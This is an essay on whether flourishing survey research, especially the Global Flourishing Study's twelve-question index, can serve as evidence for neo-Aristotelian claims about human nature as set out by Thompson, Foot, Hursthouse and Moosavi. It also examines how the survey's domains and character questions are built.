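# Flourishing research as evidence for neo-Aristotelian judgments about human nature

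## Natural goodness and the measurement of flourishing

Neo-Aristotelian ethical naturalism holds that a good human being is good in much the same way as a good oak. An oak needs deep, sturdy roots to live as oaks do, and neo-Aristotelians think that, in roughly the same way, human beings need justice, courage and the other virtues to live as humans do. Three philosophers did most to give the position its modern form. Michael Thompson worked out the logic of statements about living kinds, Philippa Foot built *Natural Goodness* (2001) on his work, and Rosalind Hursthouse defended a naturalism of this sort in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Philippa Foot*, much of the controversy over Foot's book is about what role facts about human beings should play in moral philosophy.

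Flourishing research is a younger field, with roots in epidemiology and psychology. Researchers ask large numbers of people to rate how happy, healthy, purposeful or well connected they are, and look for what correlates with high and low ratings. Some of them, like the philosophers, cite Aristotle. The surveys could count for or against what the philosophers say about human nature if both groups are talking about the same thing, but it is far from obvious that they are.

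### How a kind of animal lives

In *The Representation of Life*, first published in 1995, Thompson starts from a way of talking familiar from nature documentaries. He imagines footage of particular bobcats in one particular spring. The narrator says that when the snow melts the female bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs and nurses them for several weeks, while the screen shows one mother with exactly three. If those cubs die of distemper, the film-maker can honestly finish the summer scenes with another family, because her subject is the bobcat rather than those individuals. Thompson calls this subject a life form, meaning the kind of living thing an individual is, considered as the standard for judging its parts, traits and activities. He calls statements such as "bobcats breed in the spring" natural-historical judgments, or Aristotelian categoricals. Their standard form is "the S is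 F", in a present tense that is as correct in winter as in spring.

Such a statement can be true even when few members of the species fit it, so it isn't shorthand for a claim about numbers. "All bobcats breed in the spring" is false, since some never breed. "Most" works better for bobcats but fails for other species. The mayfly breeds shortly before dying, but most mayflies die long before they can breed. Thompson (2007), in *Apprehending Human Form*, invents a jellyfish that lays hundreds of eggs. In the naturalist's account, each egg becomes a polyp and then an adult. This account is correct even though only a small proportion of the actual eggs develop this way. If even a sizeable proportion did, the seas would fill with jellyfish within a few generations.

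Judgments of the form "the S is F" also differ logically from claims about majorities, because "the S is F" and "the S is G" together imply that the S is both F and G. If 60 per cent of a population have one trait and 60 per cent have another, as few as 20 per cent may have both. By combining many true judgments about the bobcat, a naturalist can arrive at a true description that fits no bobcat that has ever lived. Thompson accepts this consequence.

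In *The Representation of Life*, Thompson objects to reading the statement as "bobcats breed in the spring unless something interferes", because we have to know how bobcats live before we can say what counts as interference. For example, bobcat cubs develop if their mother nurses them and wither if she leaves them alone, whereas caterpillars need no nursing. No one regards the nursing as outside interference with the cub's development, because nursing is part of how bobcats live.

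Up to this point there is no evaluation. Thompson denies that "the horse has four legs" contains a hidden "ought". The evaluation arrives in a separate step, for which he gives a rule of inference:

- The S is F.
- This S is not F.
- Therefore this S is defective in that it is not F.

The domestic cat has four legs and Tibbles has three, so Tibbles has what Thompson calls a natural defect. Thompson compares this inference with a made-up rule for oddness: most A's are F, this A is not, therefore this A is odd. He thinks the behaviour of the majority has little to do with the individual, but the life form has everything to do with it, because an observer needs the life form to describe the individual at all. Cell division, for example, is reproduction in a bacterium, but a similar division in a human is growth or self-maintenance. Someone who looked only at the dividing cell, without knowing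 the kind of organism, could not tell which was happening. So judging an animal defective relies only on what was already needed to describe it as an animal of that kind.

### What Foot added

Foot thought that Thompson's rule counted too many traits as grounds for evaluation. The blue tit has a round blue patch on its head, and the male peacock has a brightly coloured tail. Both statements could go into a field guide, so by Thompson's rule a tit without a patch would be as defective as a peacock without a bright tail. Foot's correction, as Levy (2009) explains it, is that only teleological judgments, those that bear on what a trait is for, can ground an evaluation. In plants and animals, these concern self-maintenance and reproduction. The peacock's tail attracts mates, whereas the tit's patch, Foot supposed, has no such role. Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary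 Objection*, singles out Foot's phrase that the trait must play a part in the characteristic life of the kind. A tit without its patch is then merely unusual, in the words of Land (2019), while a peacock without its bright tail is defective. Foot may have been wrong about tits. If the patch turned out to help them find mates, her condition would still hold, and a tit without a patch would count as defective.

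For Foot, an individual is naturally good in so far as it has what plays a part in the characteristic life of its kind, and naturally defective in so far as it lacks this. Neither guarantees how things turn out. In her example, the swiftest deer, ahead of the others, is the one that falls into the hunter's trap. *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* (Lott, 2018) argues that goodness and benefit are still more closely connected than some readers conclude, who take Foot to mean that the two merely tend to go together. The trap is bad for the deer because it stops the deer from doing what deer do, and swiftness is one of the capacities that fit a deer for doing it. On Lott's reading, what is good for a creature is whatever furthers the characteristic life of its kind. To live that life, the creature needs both good capacities and the luck to be able to use them. A study in which just people fared no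 better than unjust people would therefore not by itself refute Foot, since one would first have to know what had got in the just people's way.

Foot moves from animals to ethics by way of faculties such as sight, which she judges relative to the species. A human being who cannot see a tomato ripen has defective eyesight, but a house cat that cannot see it does not. Foot treats practical reason, the capacity to act on reasons, as a faculty like sight and memory, and judges its exercise by the same standard. On her account, people who recognize that a promise binds them but give that fact no weight are reasoning badly for human beings. A settled disposition to do so is a defect of the will, which makes vice a form of natural defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* describes her earlier view, from 1978, that virtues correct tendencies human beings generally have. People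 need courage, for example, because fear easily gets the better of them. On that view, she wrote, "everything is seen to depend on what human nature is like".

Thompson separates a formal part of the theory from a substantive part. The formal part is the claim that judgments about good and bad action have the same logical form as judgments about good and bad eyesight. This settles less about right and wrong than one might think. Callicles, the character in Plato who regards justice as shackles on the strong, could accept it and still hold that undamaged human beings take what they can get. Thompson even allows that Callicles might be right about Martians. Answering him about human beings requires the substantive part, which consists of true statements about how human beings live, and these do not follow from logic alone.

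### Hursthouse's four ends

Hursthouse says more than Foot about the criteria for such evaluations. In *On Virtue Ethics*, she starts with plants, whose parts and operations serve two ends, the survival of the individual and the continuance of the species. For animals that can feel and enjoy things, she adds a third end, characteristic freedom from pain and characteristic enjoyment. For social animals, she adds a fourth, the good functioning of the group. A wolf that eats with the pack but never joins the hunt is defective by this fourth end, however well it does by the other three.

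Because human beings can reason, observing what most of them do does not settle how they characteristically secure the four ends, or which traits of character make them good. Male polar bears take no part in rearing their cubs, and there is nothing wrong with them for that. A human father who takes no part in rearing his children cannot excuse himself by pointing to other fathers, even if most of them do the same, because he can ask whether there is good reason to live like that. Human beings also find food, raise children and run their groups in many different ways. Hursthouse says that what is characteristic of them is to do all of this in a rational way, meaning a way that they can rightly see as good and as something they have reason to do.

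The word "rightly" makes the description of human life normative from the start, and Hursthouse accepts the result that many people do not live in the characteristically human way. But the four ends still constrain what can count as a virtue. A trait that regularly ruined the groups whose members had it would be a poor candidate, whatever its admirers thought of it. Ordinary facts therefore seem to matter, including facts about how traits affect the people who have them and those around them.

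### Measuring flourishing

In a 2017 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, "On the Promotion of Human Flourishing", the Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele argued that researchers had been studying outcomes that were too narrow, such as income or a single disease. He proposed that they study how a person's life goes across several areas at once. Broader outcomes change which influences stand out. Exercise, sleep and not smoking matter most for physical health, but for flourishing as a whole he picked out family, work, education and religious community, because they are common and have fairly large effects in several areas of life.

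VanderWeele's work has its home in Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, which began in 2016. VanderWeele, in *Human Flourishing*, the Program's introduction to its approach, defines flourishing as "a state in which all aspects of a person's life are good", and he includes the person's community and surroundings. No one could measure all of that, as he says himself. The Program therefore works with six domains, or areas of life:

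- happiness, including satisfaction with one's life
- health, both bodily and mental
- meaning, or a sense of purpose
- character, which covers the virtues
- relationships with other people
- financial security

VanderWeele argues that nearly everyone wants the first five for their own sake; the sixth is on the list as a means to the others. The Program's short questionnaire has two questions on each domain, each answered on a scale from 0 to 10. Its largest application so far is the Global Flourishing Study (GFS), a project with Baylor University and the polling company Gallup. The first wave covered 202,898 people in 22 countries and territories, and the study is to survey the same people every year for five waves.

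The word "flourishing" now has two uses, and much confusion comes from switching between them. In neo-Aristotelian ethics, flourishing is living well as a member of one's kind. In survey research, the word can also refer to a flourishing score, the average of a person's answers to a questionnaire. VanderWeele writes that someone who gives up comfort, health or money to serve people in need may get a lower score without flourishing any less, and that a self-contented mafia boss is very happy but not truly flourishing. Foot would agree about the mafia boss, because the happiness that interested her, as Lott quotes her, is "enjoyment in attaining, and in pursuing, right ends". Someone who rates their happiness as 9 on a questionnaire reports enjoyment, but not whether their ends are right.

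### Two questions

The first question about this research is whether its data can support natural-historical judgments about human beings. Surveys yield averages, percentages and correlations, and Thompson's judgments are none of these. Taken at face value, a finding about what most people do is a premise for his rule about oddness, not his rule about defect. Yet observation must be able to support natural-historical judgments somehow, because naturalists learn how the jellyfish lives only by observing individual jellyfish. Neo-Aristotelians and their critics disagree about whether observation has the same standing in the human case, where practical reason is part of what one is trying to describe.

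The second question is whether the measures already assume the judgments they are supposed to support. VanderWeele writes that we can't say what it means for a living thing to do well without a conception of what that thing is, and he supplies one for human beings. In his account, human beings have bodies, so health is part of their flourishing; they have feelings, so happiness is too; and they have reason, will and social ties, so meaning, character and relationships are as well. Much of this is close to Foot's view. But if the domains come from a view about human nature, high scores on them cannot simply be offered as evidence for that view. This problem is greatest for character. A researcher who reports that people of good character have higher flourishing scores must take into account that two of the twelve answers in the score are about character.

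Both questions matter more for an AI system that tries to study ethics empirically than for a human reader. Thompson points out that people know some general facts about their own life form from within. They can know by reflecting on their own case that human beings can be hungry, feel pain and act on purpose, while a Martian would have to learn this through a telescope. He suggests more tentatively that ethical knowledge could also be knowledge of one's own form that does not rest on observation. Thompson was not writing about machines. Unlike his Martian, an AI system has taken in an enormous quantity of first-person testimony about human life, but it has never been hungry or had a childhood. A large public data set with standard scales could look to it like the most objective evidence about how human beings live well. If the scores do not bear on that question, the system would be confidently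 mistaken about what it had learned. If they do, but the researchers' own picture of a good life went into the scales, the system would take that picture for a finding and have no upbringing or experience of its own to check it against.

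## What evidence a judgment about human nature would need

Whether a survey bears on human nature depends on what someone wants to claim about human nature. Four claims are easy to run together. For any trait or activity F, a person might hold:

1. Most humans have F (the majority claim).
2. The human being has F (the life-form claim).
3. F plays a part in how humans live and reach their ends (the role claim).
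4. A human who lacks F is defective in that respect (the defect claim).

Claims further down the list commit a speaker more to a standard for human beings. The list isn't strictly ordered by logical strength, because a life-form claim can be true while the matching majority claim is false, as with the jellyfish, most of whose eggs die.

"Human children are raised with affectionate care" is a useful test case. The sentence could appear in a field guide to human beings, but most people will also read it as a standard for parents. Upbringing also matters to the philosophical dispute, since Thompson describes the quarrel with Callicles as partly about which ways of raising a child do damage and which produce a sound practical understanding.

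### The four claims applied to child-rearing

Researchers could establish the majority claim by counting. They could visit a random sample of homes, or ask adults how their parents treated them and allow for faulty memories. First they would have to decide what counts as affectionate care. A father who never hugs his children but walks them to school every day may be showing affection in a way an outsider would miss. Once the researchers agreed on a definition, counting would settle the majority claim but not the others. If a war orphaned most of a generation, the majority claim would be false of that generation, but nobody would conclude that human beings had become a kind of animal that does without parents.

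Thompson's jellyfish story is a useful model of how observation can help with the life-form claim. His naturalist takes the first specimen for a deformed member of a familiar species, perhaps damaged by some chemical in the water. But the reef turns out to be full of similar animals, and so does another reef many miles south, out of reach of any similar pollution. The supposed deformity now looks like the normal anatomy of an unknown species. The second reef matters more than the number of specimens because it rules out pollution as the explanation. The naturalist then builds up a set of judgments that explain one another.

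The counterpart for child-rearing would be a comparison of societies that differ in wealth, religion and household form and have had little influence on one another. A few dozen well-chosen societies might be better evidence than a million interviews in one country. It would also help if the claim fitted with other facts about human beings. Human children cannot feed themselves for years, they learn to speak from the people around them, and they need someone to be patient with them in the meantime. A claim about affection that helps to explain how children get this care and learn to speak has better support than an isolated regularity.

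Child-rearing customs vary and change. *Changing Our Nature* (2023), a paper on ethical naturalism and history, argues that the notions of species and life form don't require an ahistorical picture of human nature. If that is right, variation alone is not an objection. But the defender has to state the claim broadly enough to cover care by grandmothers, wet nurses and older sisters, and risks stating it so broadly that any treatment that keeps a child alive would satisfy it.

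Callicles could accept every one of these observations. He thinks an ordinary upbringing shackles the strong, so he would take its similarity across societies as a sign of how far the damage extends. He thinks this damage affects the whole human world, and no undamaged group is available for comparison, since every human being who can be studied grew up among other human beings. One can fairly ask him what an undamaged human life would look like and how its parts would fit together. To answer, he would need to give a better overall picture of human life, and no single further observation could replace that picture.

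The role claim requires evidence about what affectionate care does. Researchers can follow children over many years. They can also help a randomly selected group of parents to be warmer and compare the results, which separates the effects of warmth from those of money or inherited temperament. If we take Hursthouse's four ends as the standard, researchers would ask whether children raised with affection are more likely to survive, raise children of their own, enjoy their lives and work well with others. If warmth made no difference to any of these, the role claim would be hard to defend. Of the four claims, it is probably the one that follow-up studies and trials can test most directly.

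Even good causal evidence would not be enough, because something can be useful to a creature without being part of how its kind lives. Spectacles, for example, help millions of people to see, but wearing them isn't part of how human beings see. Moosavi reports that Lott makes a similar point about animals, that an accidental benefit doesn't count as a function. Establishing the role claim therefore requires support for the life-form claim as well. A study also can't show that Hursthouse's four ends are the right ones, or how to weigh them when they conflict. For example, an upbringing that produced loyal but miserable soldiers might be good for the group but bad for the soldiers' enjoyment.

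On Thompson's account, the defect claim needs no further evidence about the kind, only evidence about the individual. Some philosophers deny that this works for human nature in general. They think that human nature has parts that are good for us and parts that are bad, and that nothing normative follows merely from a trait being part of it. *Is There a Role for ‘Human Nature’ in Debates About Human Enhancement?* (2015) calls this position the Inert View and rejects it. Foot's narrower rule partly answers their objection, but it doesn't obviously exclude traits that play a horrible part in the life of the kind.

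The child-care sentence also has the wrong subject for a defect claim. A child whose parents neglect it is unlucky, like Foot's swift deer in the trap. The neglect may later damage the child, but being neglected is not itself a defect. Any defect here is in the parents, so the claim should be that human parents raise their children with affectionate care. Even then, a mother who is too ill to hold her baby shows no defect of will. An observer can see that she doesn't hold the baby, but whether her reason is good enough is a different kind of question.

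Thompson thinks people can judge which upbringings are sound for human beings only by using their basic judgments about what makes sense and what counts as a reason. He adds that each person must recognize these judgments as the result of their own upbringing and reflection. So a man whose parents raised him coldly might look at the same families as everyone else and sincerely see nothing missing.

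### The objection from nasty traits

Critics of Foot have asked what follows from treating the role claim as a scientific claim, and Moosavi describes three philosophers' versions of this objection. Chrisoula Andreou points out that sociobiologists have found plausible functions in survival and reproduction for maternal love, and just as readily for mothers' killing of infants of one sex. If a reproductive function is enough to make the affectionate care in the child-care example naturally good, it should be enough to make infanticide naturally good too.

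Elijah Millgram cites research suggesting that people value high rank too much for any kind of justice, and that natural selection has disposed men to rape in some circumstances. Scott Woodcock draws on models of cooperation in which altruism survives only within limits, and he claims that the most effective ways to keep free-riders out of a group of altruists involve prejudice against outsiders. Philosophers call this difficulty the Pollyanna Problem because it seems naively optimistic to expect human nature, as science describes it, to match our idea of virtue.

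Moosavi doesn't think neo-Aristotelians can defend their view just by replying that some of this science is bad, though she notes that several scholars have attacked it, particularly the claims about rape. People formed their views about justice and benevolence without consulting evolutionary psychology, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if better research agreed with them. She also finds it implausible that a discovery in biology could show that benevolence is not a virtue. Defending Foot by saying that the studies have not confirmed the nasty traits concedes too much, because a later study might confirm them.

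Lott and John Hacker-Wright instead deny that the studies bear on the question. As Moosavi reconstructs the argument, Lott holds that natural goodness concerns how a kind characteristically achieves its ends, and that human beings characteristically do so through practical reason. Understanding practical reason requires understanding what justifies an action. Empirical scientists do not investigate that, but a practically wise person understands it, having a good grasp of reasons and values. So even perfect evidence about the reproductive effects of infanticide would not settle whether a mother could have good reason to kill her daughter, and hence whether doing so belongs to a good human life.

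This seems right about infanticide, and it fits the child-care example, where observation could not settle what the mother's reasons were. But the argument works only for people who already trust somebody's practical wisdom. Moosavi observes that it would not convince a moral sceptic, since it assumes that there are virtuous people with the relevant knowledge. It also moves the theory far from judgments about oaks and bobcats. Eckert (2025) lists the standard objections to this kind of naturalism, including that it relies on an outdated idea of nature and, especially against Thompson, that it slides back towards Kant's view that ethics is known a priori. Eckert thinks these objections misread Foot and Thompson, but a defender who avoids the first by leaving biology out should still expect to face the objection about Kant.

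### Moosavi's dilemma

Moosavi turns this into a dilemma about whether the theory can be both naturalistic and morally believable. In its simplest form, the neo-Aristotelian argument runs:

- Naturalness: norms of natural goodness are natural.
- Normative Adequacy: moral norms are norms of natural goodness in the human case.
- Therefore, moral norms are natural.

The conclusion follows, but it is hard to find one definition of natural goodness that makes both premises true. Defining it as whatever has an evolutionary function satisfies Naturalness, because evolutionary functions are plainly part of nature, but Normative Adequacy fails if infanticide or xenophobia has such a function. Defining it as whatever a practically wise person recognizes as good in human life satisfies Normative Adequacy, but Naturalness then needs a defence, since norms of practical reason are no more obviously natural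 than moral norms are. Moosavi thinks Lott's reply faces this second problem. Lott explains how someone could know what is naturally good for human beings, but the critics want to know whether what that person knows is part of the natural world.

Someone could be a naturalist about what moral facts are without being one about how people discover them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* gives the example of Russ Shafer-Landau, who holds that natural facts entirely make up moral facts but calls himself a non-naturalist because he thinks people know moral facts by intuition and reflection, not by scientific methods. Moosavi, in *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, recommends this combination to neo-Aristotelians. Lott, she reports, thinks neo-Aristotelians aren't committed to naturalism about what moral facts are. That would let him give up Naturalness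 and avoid the dilemma, but he would lose a straightforward answer to sceptics who say that moral facts, if there were any, would be a strange addition to the natural world.

Moosavi's way of keeping Naturalness is to split it in two. The refined argument has three premises:

- Grounding: norms of natural goodness in plants and non-human animals are natural.
- Continuity: if those norms are natural, then so are norms of natural goodness in human beings.
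- Normative Adequacy: moral norms are norms of natural goodness in human beings.

Foot thought it a plain fact that an owl that cannot see in the dark has defective sight. If that is a natural fact, and dishonesty is the same kind of defect in a person, then it is also a natural fact that dishonesty is a defect. On this version, the claim that honesty is good therefore does not have to be derived from a value-free description of the human species.

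Moosavi uses an argument from William Fitzpatrick to show that the difficulty recurs elsewhere. Fitzpatrick argues that the ultimate biological function of an organism's parts and behaviour is to replicate its genes, which often does the organism no good. Male elephant seals, for example, compete for exclusive control of females in fights that injure or kill some of the males. If natural goodness in animals means serving gene replication, Grounding is secure, but Continuity fails because no neo-Aristotelian would accept gene replication as the model for human virtue. If it means serving the animal's characteristic life, Continuity holds, but a critic can ask whether seals and oaks really flourish or people merely talk as if they did.

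Thompson would answer that nobody can even recognize something as alive without thinking of it as having a life form. Moosavi replies that this shows at most how people ordinarily think, which can be wrong. People tend to assume, for example, that a moving object needs something to keep pushing it, but in Newton's physics it does not. Lott and Hacker-Wright further argue that biologists must already rely on the concept of a life form because they study living things. Moosavi answers that scientists may abandon the concepts they first used to describe their subject, as they did in organic chemistry. The field began as the study of compounds from living organisms, and chemists once explained the special features of these compounds by a vital force. After they found that the same compounds could come from non-living sources, they redefined the field around carbon and no longer needed the force.

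Moosavi therefore concludes that neo-Aristotelians have commitments that science could undermine, but these concern living things in general. Biologists can help determine whether the best account of plants and animals needs the concept of a whole organism with a characteristic life, but not whether justice is a virtue. Accounts of evolution in terms of gene frequencies don't seem to need this concept. She is encouraged by more recent work on development and inheritance, which has led some biologists and philosophers to treat organisms as the main agents of evolution. Even if they are right, neo-Aristotelians would still have to show that these organisms are the kind that Thompson describes. If they are wrong, justice would still be a virtue, but neo-Aristotelians would have to give up the continuity they see between human beings and other living things.

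All this gives a role to biology but not to flourishing research, since no survey of people could show whether oaks flourish. Moosavi makes a more useful point in her other paper, that scientific findings surely help to fill in the details of natural-historical judgments. Child-rearing has many such details. A wise parent may know without any study that children need looking after, but can't work out by wisdom alone how much warmth an infant needs, at what age, or whether one devoted adult is enough.

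### Justifying a picture of human nature

Some Aristotelians want to draw more on science. Kvarberg, in *Natural Normativity*, starts from the view that it is good in itself for living beings to flourish, and that flourishing is a complex functional property relative to a life form. He distinguishes philosophers who ground the functions in biological kinds from those who interpret them from an internal point of view. Kvarberg thinks both approaches face compelling objections, so he proposes a new version of the biological approach that includes the cultural side of human nature.

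If only survival and reproduction count, bedtime stories matter to a child's upbringing only insofar as they affect these. Adding culture might help, because a broader account could also count learning a language or a craft among the purposes of parental care, and a trait's effect on reproduction would no longer settle whether it was good. But culture also includes foot-binding, so any such account needs a way to tell which customs belong to human flourishing without relying on the moral judgments it was meant to explain.

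In *Perfection and Success*, von Kriegstein makes a closely related complaint about the theory that well-being consists in developing and exercising central human capacities. Its defenders argue in its favour that it explains why the familiar items belong on a list of what is good for people. Von Kriegstein argues that the theory yields a plausible list only if its defenders use such a list at every stage to shape the details. A list produced this way gives the theory no independent support. An account of cultural functions would face the same complaint if its author chose the functions with the desired virtues in mind.

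Those who prefer the internal point of view also face a problem in justifying their judgments. In *Ethical Naturalism and the Justification of Claims about Human Form*, Jordan (2016) discusses Thompson and Hacker-Wright, who say it is a mistake to read Foot as trying to justify her picture of human soundness and defect. On their reading, she relies on moral norms that have no further ground. Jordan considers this a weakness and thinks Foot's followers should explain how they could be justifiably confident in those norms. Jordan offers a coherentist account, in which beliefs gain support from how well they fit together.

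Jordan's approach would give research a role. Suppose someone believes that parents ought to show affection, that children become capable of trust by being able to rely on somebody, and that a particular neglectful father is failing his son. A study of how trust develops could strengthen this set of beliefs or force a revision in it, but could not replace it. Snow (2023) similarly holds that empirical support for part of a neo-Aristotelian theory of society is an advantage, but that empirical concerns should not drive the theoretical work.

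The usual worry about coherentism applies here, because Callicles may have a coherent set of beliefs of his own. Evidence can still count against his beliefs if he makes a claim specific enough to test. Researchers can test the claim that affection makes gifted children timid, for example, but they have nothing to test if he says only that strong people are entitled to more than others.

### Whether well-being data are different

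The evidence in the Pollyanna Problem concerns reproductive success, which flourishing researchers don't measure. They ask people how their lives are going. This is an advantage, because people rightly take happiness and health into account when they think about how to live, so data on them are closer to a judgment of goodness from the start. A mother deciding what to do about a newborn daughter need not care how many copies of her genes she will leave, but the girl's chance of a happy life is plainly a reason to keep her. Nobody analysing how lives go would count the daughter's death as a success, although a survey of adults would miss her because it reaches only those who survived.

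Dominance and prejudice are harder cases. People near the top of steep hierarchies might turn out to rate their lives more highly because they enjoy being above others, or members of groups that despise outsiders might report unusually warm relationships with one another. Millgram's and Woodcock's objections would then apply again, with well-being in place of reproduction. Neo-Aristotelians would still not call contempt a virtue. They would say, as Lott does about evolutionary psychology, that the findings don't show what is good in human life. But if they can say this about unwelcome well-being data, they can't treat the data they welcome as proof.

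It is also unclear whether well-being data are about the life form at all. In a footnote, Moosavi considers the idea that an animal's welfare depends entirely on its desires and its capacity for pleasure and pain. She thinks welfare in this sense is unsuitable for a naturalist account of virtue because it comes from the individual's psychology rather than its life form. A person's rating of their own happiness looks much more like a report of this kind of welfare than a judgment about human beings as such. The example of elephant seals suggests that something can be bad for an animal's welfare without being bad for its flourishing. Their fights are bad for the losers' welfare, but Moosavi finds it far from obvious that fighting is bad for their flourishing, if fighting is part of how male elephant seals live.

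Brown and Potter describe a division of labour in which philosophers of well-being ask what well-being is, understood as a kind of value, and psychologists ask about its causes, consequences and general levels. A psychologist could thus discover that affectionate parents tend to have children who later report higher well-being. To get from this finding to the role claim, one has to assume that higher reported well-being is part of reaching human ends, or at least a reliable sign of it. That assumption seems reasonable for health and for much of happiness, but it is a philosophical judgment that the psychologist's data don't contain.

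Suppose a careful follow-up study showed that children raised efficiently but with little affection became adults as healthy and satisfied as anyone else. This would remove one good reason for thinking that parental affection matters. But parents might also believe that they owe a four-year-old affection because she is four and wants it, whatever sort of adult she becomes, and measuring her well-being at forty would not show that they were wrong.

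## How flourishing questionnaires are built and who decides their content

Before researchers can report an average flourishing score, such as 7.11 for the United States, someone has to define flourishing, divide life into areas, write or borrow questions about each area, and choose a rule for combining the answers. Survey specialists can help with the wording, but most of these decisions also depend on a view about what makes a human life good.

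### From a definition to six domains

*On the promotion of human flourishing* (VanderWeele, 2017) left a person's community and surroundings out of its definition of flourishing, and VanderWeele added them later. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), the main article on the study's first wave, refers to the "relative attainment" of a life good in all its aspects, because nobody attains such a life completely. VanderWeele explains elsewhere that, under the newer definition, someone who does well in a corrupt environment is not fully flourishing.

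For VanderWeele and colleagues, physical well-being is a matter of how close someone's bodily life comes to being good in every respect, and they define emotional well-being and the other domains in the same way. Because nearly everything in these definitions depends on the word "good", Foot and Callicles could both accept them but would disagree about which lives fit them. The definitions therefore can't settle what to put on a questionnaire.

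VanderWeele includes a domain in his measure of flourishing if people generally regard it as an end in itself and nearly everyone desires it. Financial security fails the first criterion, so he leaves it out of the shorter version of the measure. He includes it in a longer version because he reasons that a person with no money may not flourish for long.

Both criteria concern what people want, not whether they are right to want it. Getting from "nearly everyone wants this" to "this is part of living well" therefore takes a value judgment. That judgment is easy to accept for health but harder to accept for social rank. If Millgram's sources are right about how much people care about rank, it might meet both criteria about as well as character does, yet few people would want a flourishing score to include a question about it. VanderWeele calls the criteria useful guides, so he can leave rank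 out, but he would need a further reason to do so.

VanderWeele also used other reasons to draw up the list. Psychologists had already produced measures of qualities such as autonomy, optimism, mastery and self-acceptance. He objects that very optimistic people may have a distorted view of reality, and that too much self-acceptance might hinder growth in character. He would rather let people weigh these qualities for themselves when they say how satisfied they are with life. He adds virtue because Aristotle and later philosophers thought it central, and because it would be odd to say that a satisfied but utterly depraved person was flourishing. These are reasonable moral arguments, but they don't come from a survey of what people desire.

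There is now some evidence on whether the domains are nearly universally desired. According to VanderWeele, the Harvard programme has asked people around the world how important they consider each domain, and in most countries most people call all of them very important. These ratings are better than guesswork, but agreeing that character is very important, when an interviewer has just named it, commits a person to very little. Callicles, in Plato's Gorgias, would agree, but he would mean the character of a man who takes what he can get. The ratings also don't show that people want a domain for its own sake, since a shopkeeper might value honesty only because it brings customers back.

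Limiting the measure to what nearly everyone desires produces a list that most people can accept, but it also excludes what some of them care about most. VanderWeele says that communion with God is the most important part of a good life for many religious people, but he leaves it out of the core measure because religious traditions understand it so differently. The score also omits the community, although the newer definition includes it. VanderWeele and colleagues expect cultures to agree more about what is desirable for an individual than about the right kind of community or government. Because the score omits the community, someone who does well in a corrupt environment can score as high as anyone.

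### The twelve questions

The twelve questions in the GFS have the same wording as in VanderWeele's 2017 proposal.

| Domain | What people rate | What an answer of 10 means |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Satisfaction with life as a whole; how happy they usually feel | Completely satisfied; extremely happy |
| Health | Physical health; overall mental health | Excellent |
| Meaning | Whether the things they do are worthwhile; whether they understand their purpose in life | Completely worthwhile; strongly agree |
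| Character | Whether they always act to promote good; whether they can always give up happiness now for greater happiness later | Completely true of me |
| Relationships | Whether they are content with their friendships and relationships; whether these are as satisfying as they want | Strongly agree |
| Financial security | How often they worry about monthly living expenses; how often they worry about safety, food or housing | Never worry |

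VanderWeele borrowed most of these questions so that researchers could compare results with earlier surveys. Bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) already used the questions on happiness, health and worthwhile activities in their surveys, and those on relationships came from the Campaign to End Loneliness. Only the character questions were new. He admits that the selection has "a certain arbitrary element" and that measures of virtue and meaning in particular need more work.

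Borrowed questions come with assumptions. To agree that you understand your purpose in life, you have to think that you have one. A person who believes that lives have no purpose, and is cheerful anyway, may have to give a low answer, although it isn't clear that anything is missing from how they live. The relationship questions cover only the respondent's side of each relationship, so a husband can report being content with a marriage that makes his wife miserable. A neo-Aristotelian who thinks that friendship depends partly on how people treat their friends would want to hear from the wife too. The financial questions are about worry rather than money, so a calm person with few savings can score higher than an anxious millionaire.

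### Character by self-report

The character questions matter most for neo-Aristotelian ethics because they are the only ones directly about virtue. VanderWeele meant them to cover the four virtues that a long tradition treats as the basis of all the others. People first rate how true it is that they "always act to promote good in all circumstances", including difficult ones. Their answer is supposed to give some indication of prudence and justice. They then rate whether they can always give up some happiness now for greater happiness later, as an indication of fortitude and temperance.

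The questionnaire doesn't define "good", so each respondent has to decide what it means. One person may think of kindness to neighbours, another of loyalty to the nation, and a third of obedience to God. A religious persecutor who has never doubted his cause could honestly answer 10. Callicles could too, if he thinks that the strong promote good by ruling. Neither question would reliably identify Foot's example of a person with a bad will, who gives a binding promise no weight, unless that person regarded promise-breaking as a failure to promote good.

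The question about giving up happiness now for greater happiness later covers only a narrow part of courage and temperance. Someone saving for a house needs this ability, but so does a patient burglar. People also give up happiness for others and never get it back. A woman who spends her best years nursing a sick brother may have great fortitude without trading anything for greater happiness later.

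Modesty can also distort the scores. Suppose two women behave equally well. One remembers an afternoon when she was too tired to visit her mother, notices the words "always" and "in all circumstances", and gives herself a 6 on both questions. The other has forgotten her own lapses and gives herself two 10s. If their other answers match, the second woman's average over the twelve questions is two-thirds of a point higher. She would score higher even if she behaved somewhat worse than the first. People who care most about being good may well notice more of their own failures. If so, the error would be systematic, and a larger sample wouldn't remove it.

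VanderWeele concedes that self-reports of virtue have weaknesses, but he cites some evidence that they are related to more objective measures. A question whose answers correlate loosely with generous behaviour can be useful for comparing large groups, provided that the groups are about equally modest and have roughly the same idea of what is good. The answers are much weaker evidence that any particular high scorer is just or courageous. It is also not obvious that the two questions should be grouped together, since in the GFS willingness to promote good mostly rose with age while the capacity to wait for greater happiness fell.

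### Adding up the answers

VanderWeele originally proposed summing the scores, since he saw "no clear way of weighting across domains". The GFS uses the mean instead, which ranks people in the same order. VanderWeele and colleagues say that the result is only an average of the more meaningful domain scores, and that any such index is somewhat arbitrary because one could always include other items. They call it an index rather than a scale. The questions in a scale are all supposed to reflect one underlying thing, whereas an index may combine quite different things.

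Equal weighting is still a choice of weights. It makes a point of character worth as much as a point of financial security for everyone, although VanderWeele suggests that money may matter more below the poverty line than above it. It also lets a gain in any domain offset an equal loss in any other, so someone whose character rating falls by three points can keep the same overall score if their financial security rating rises by three.

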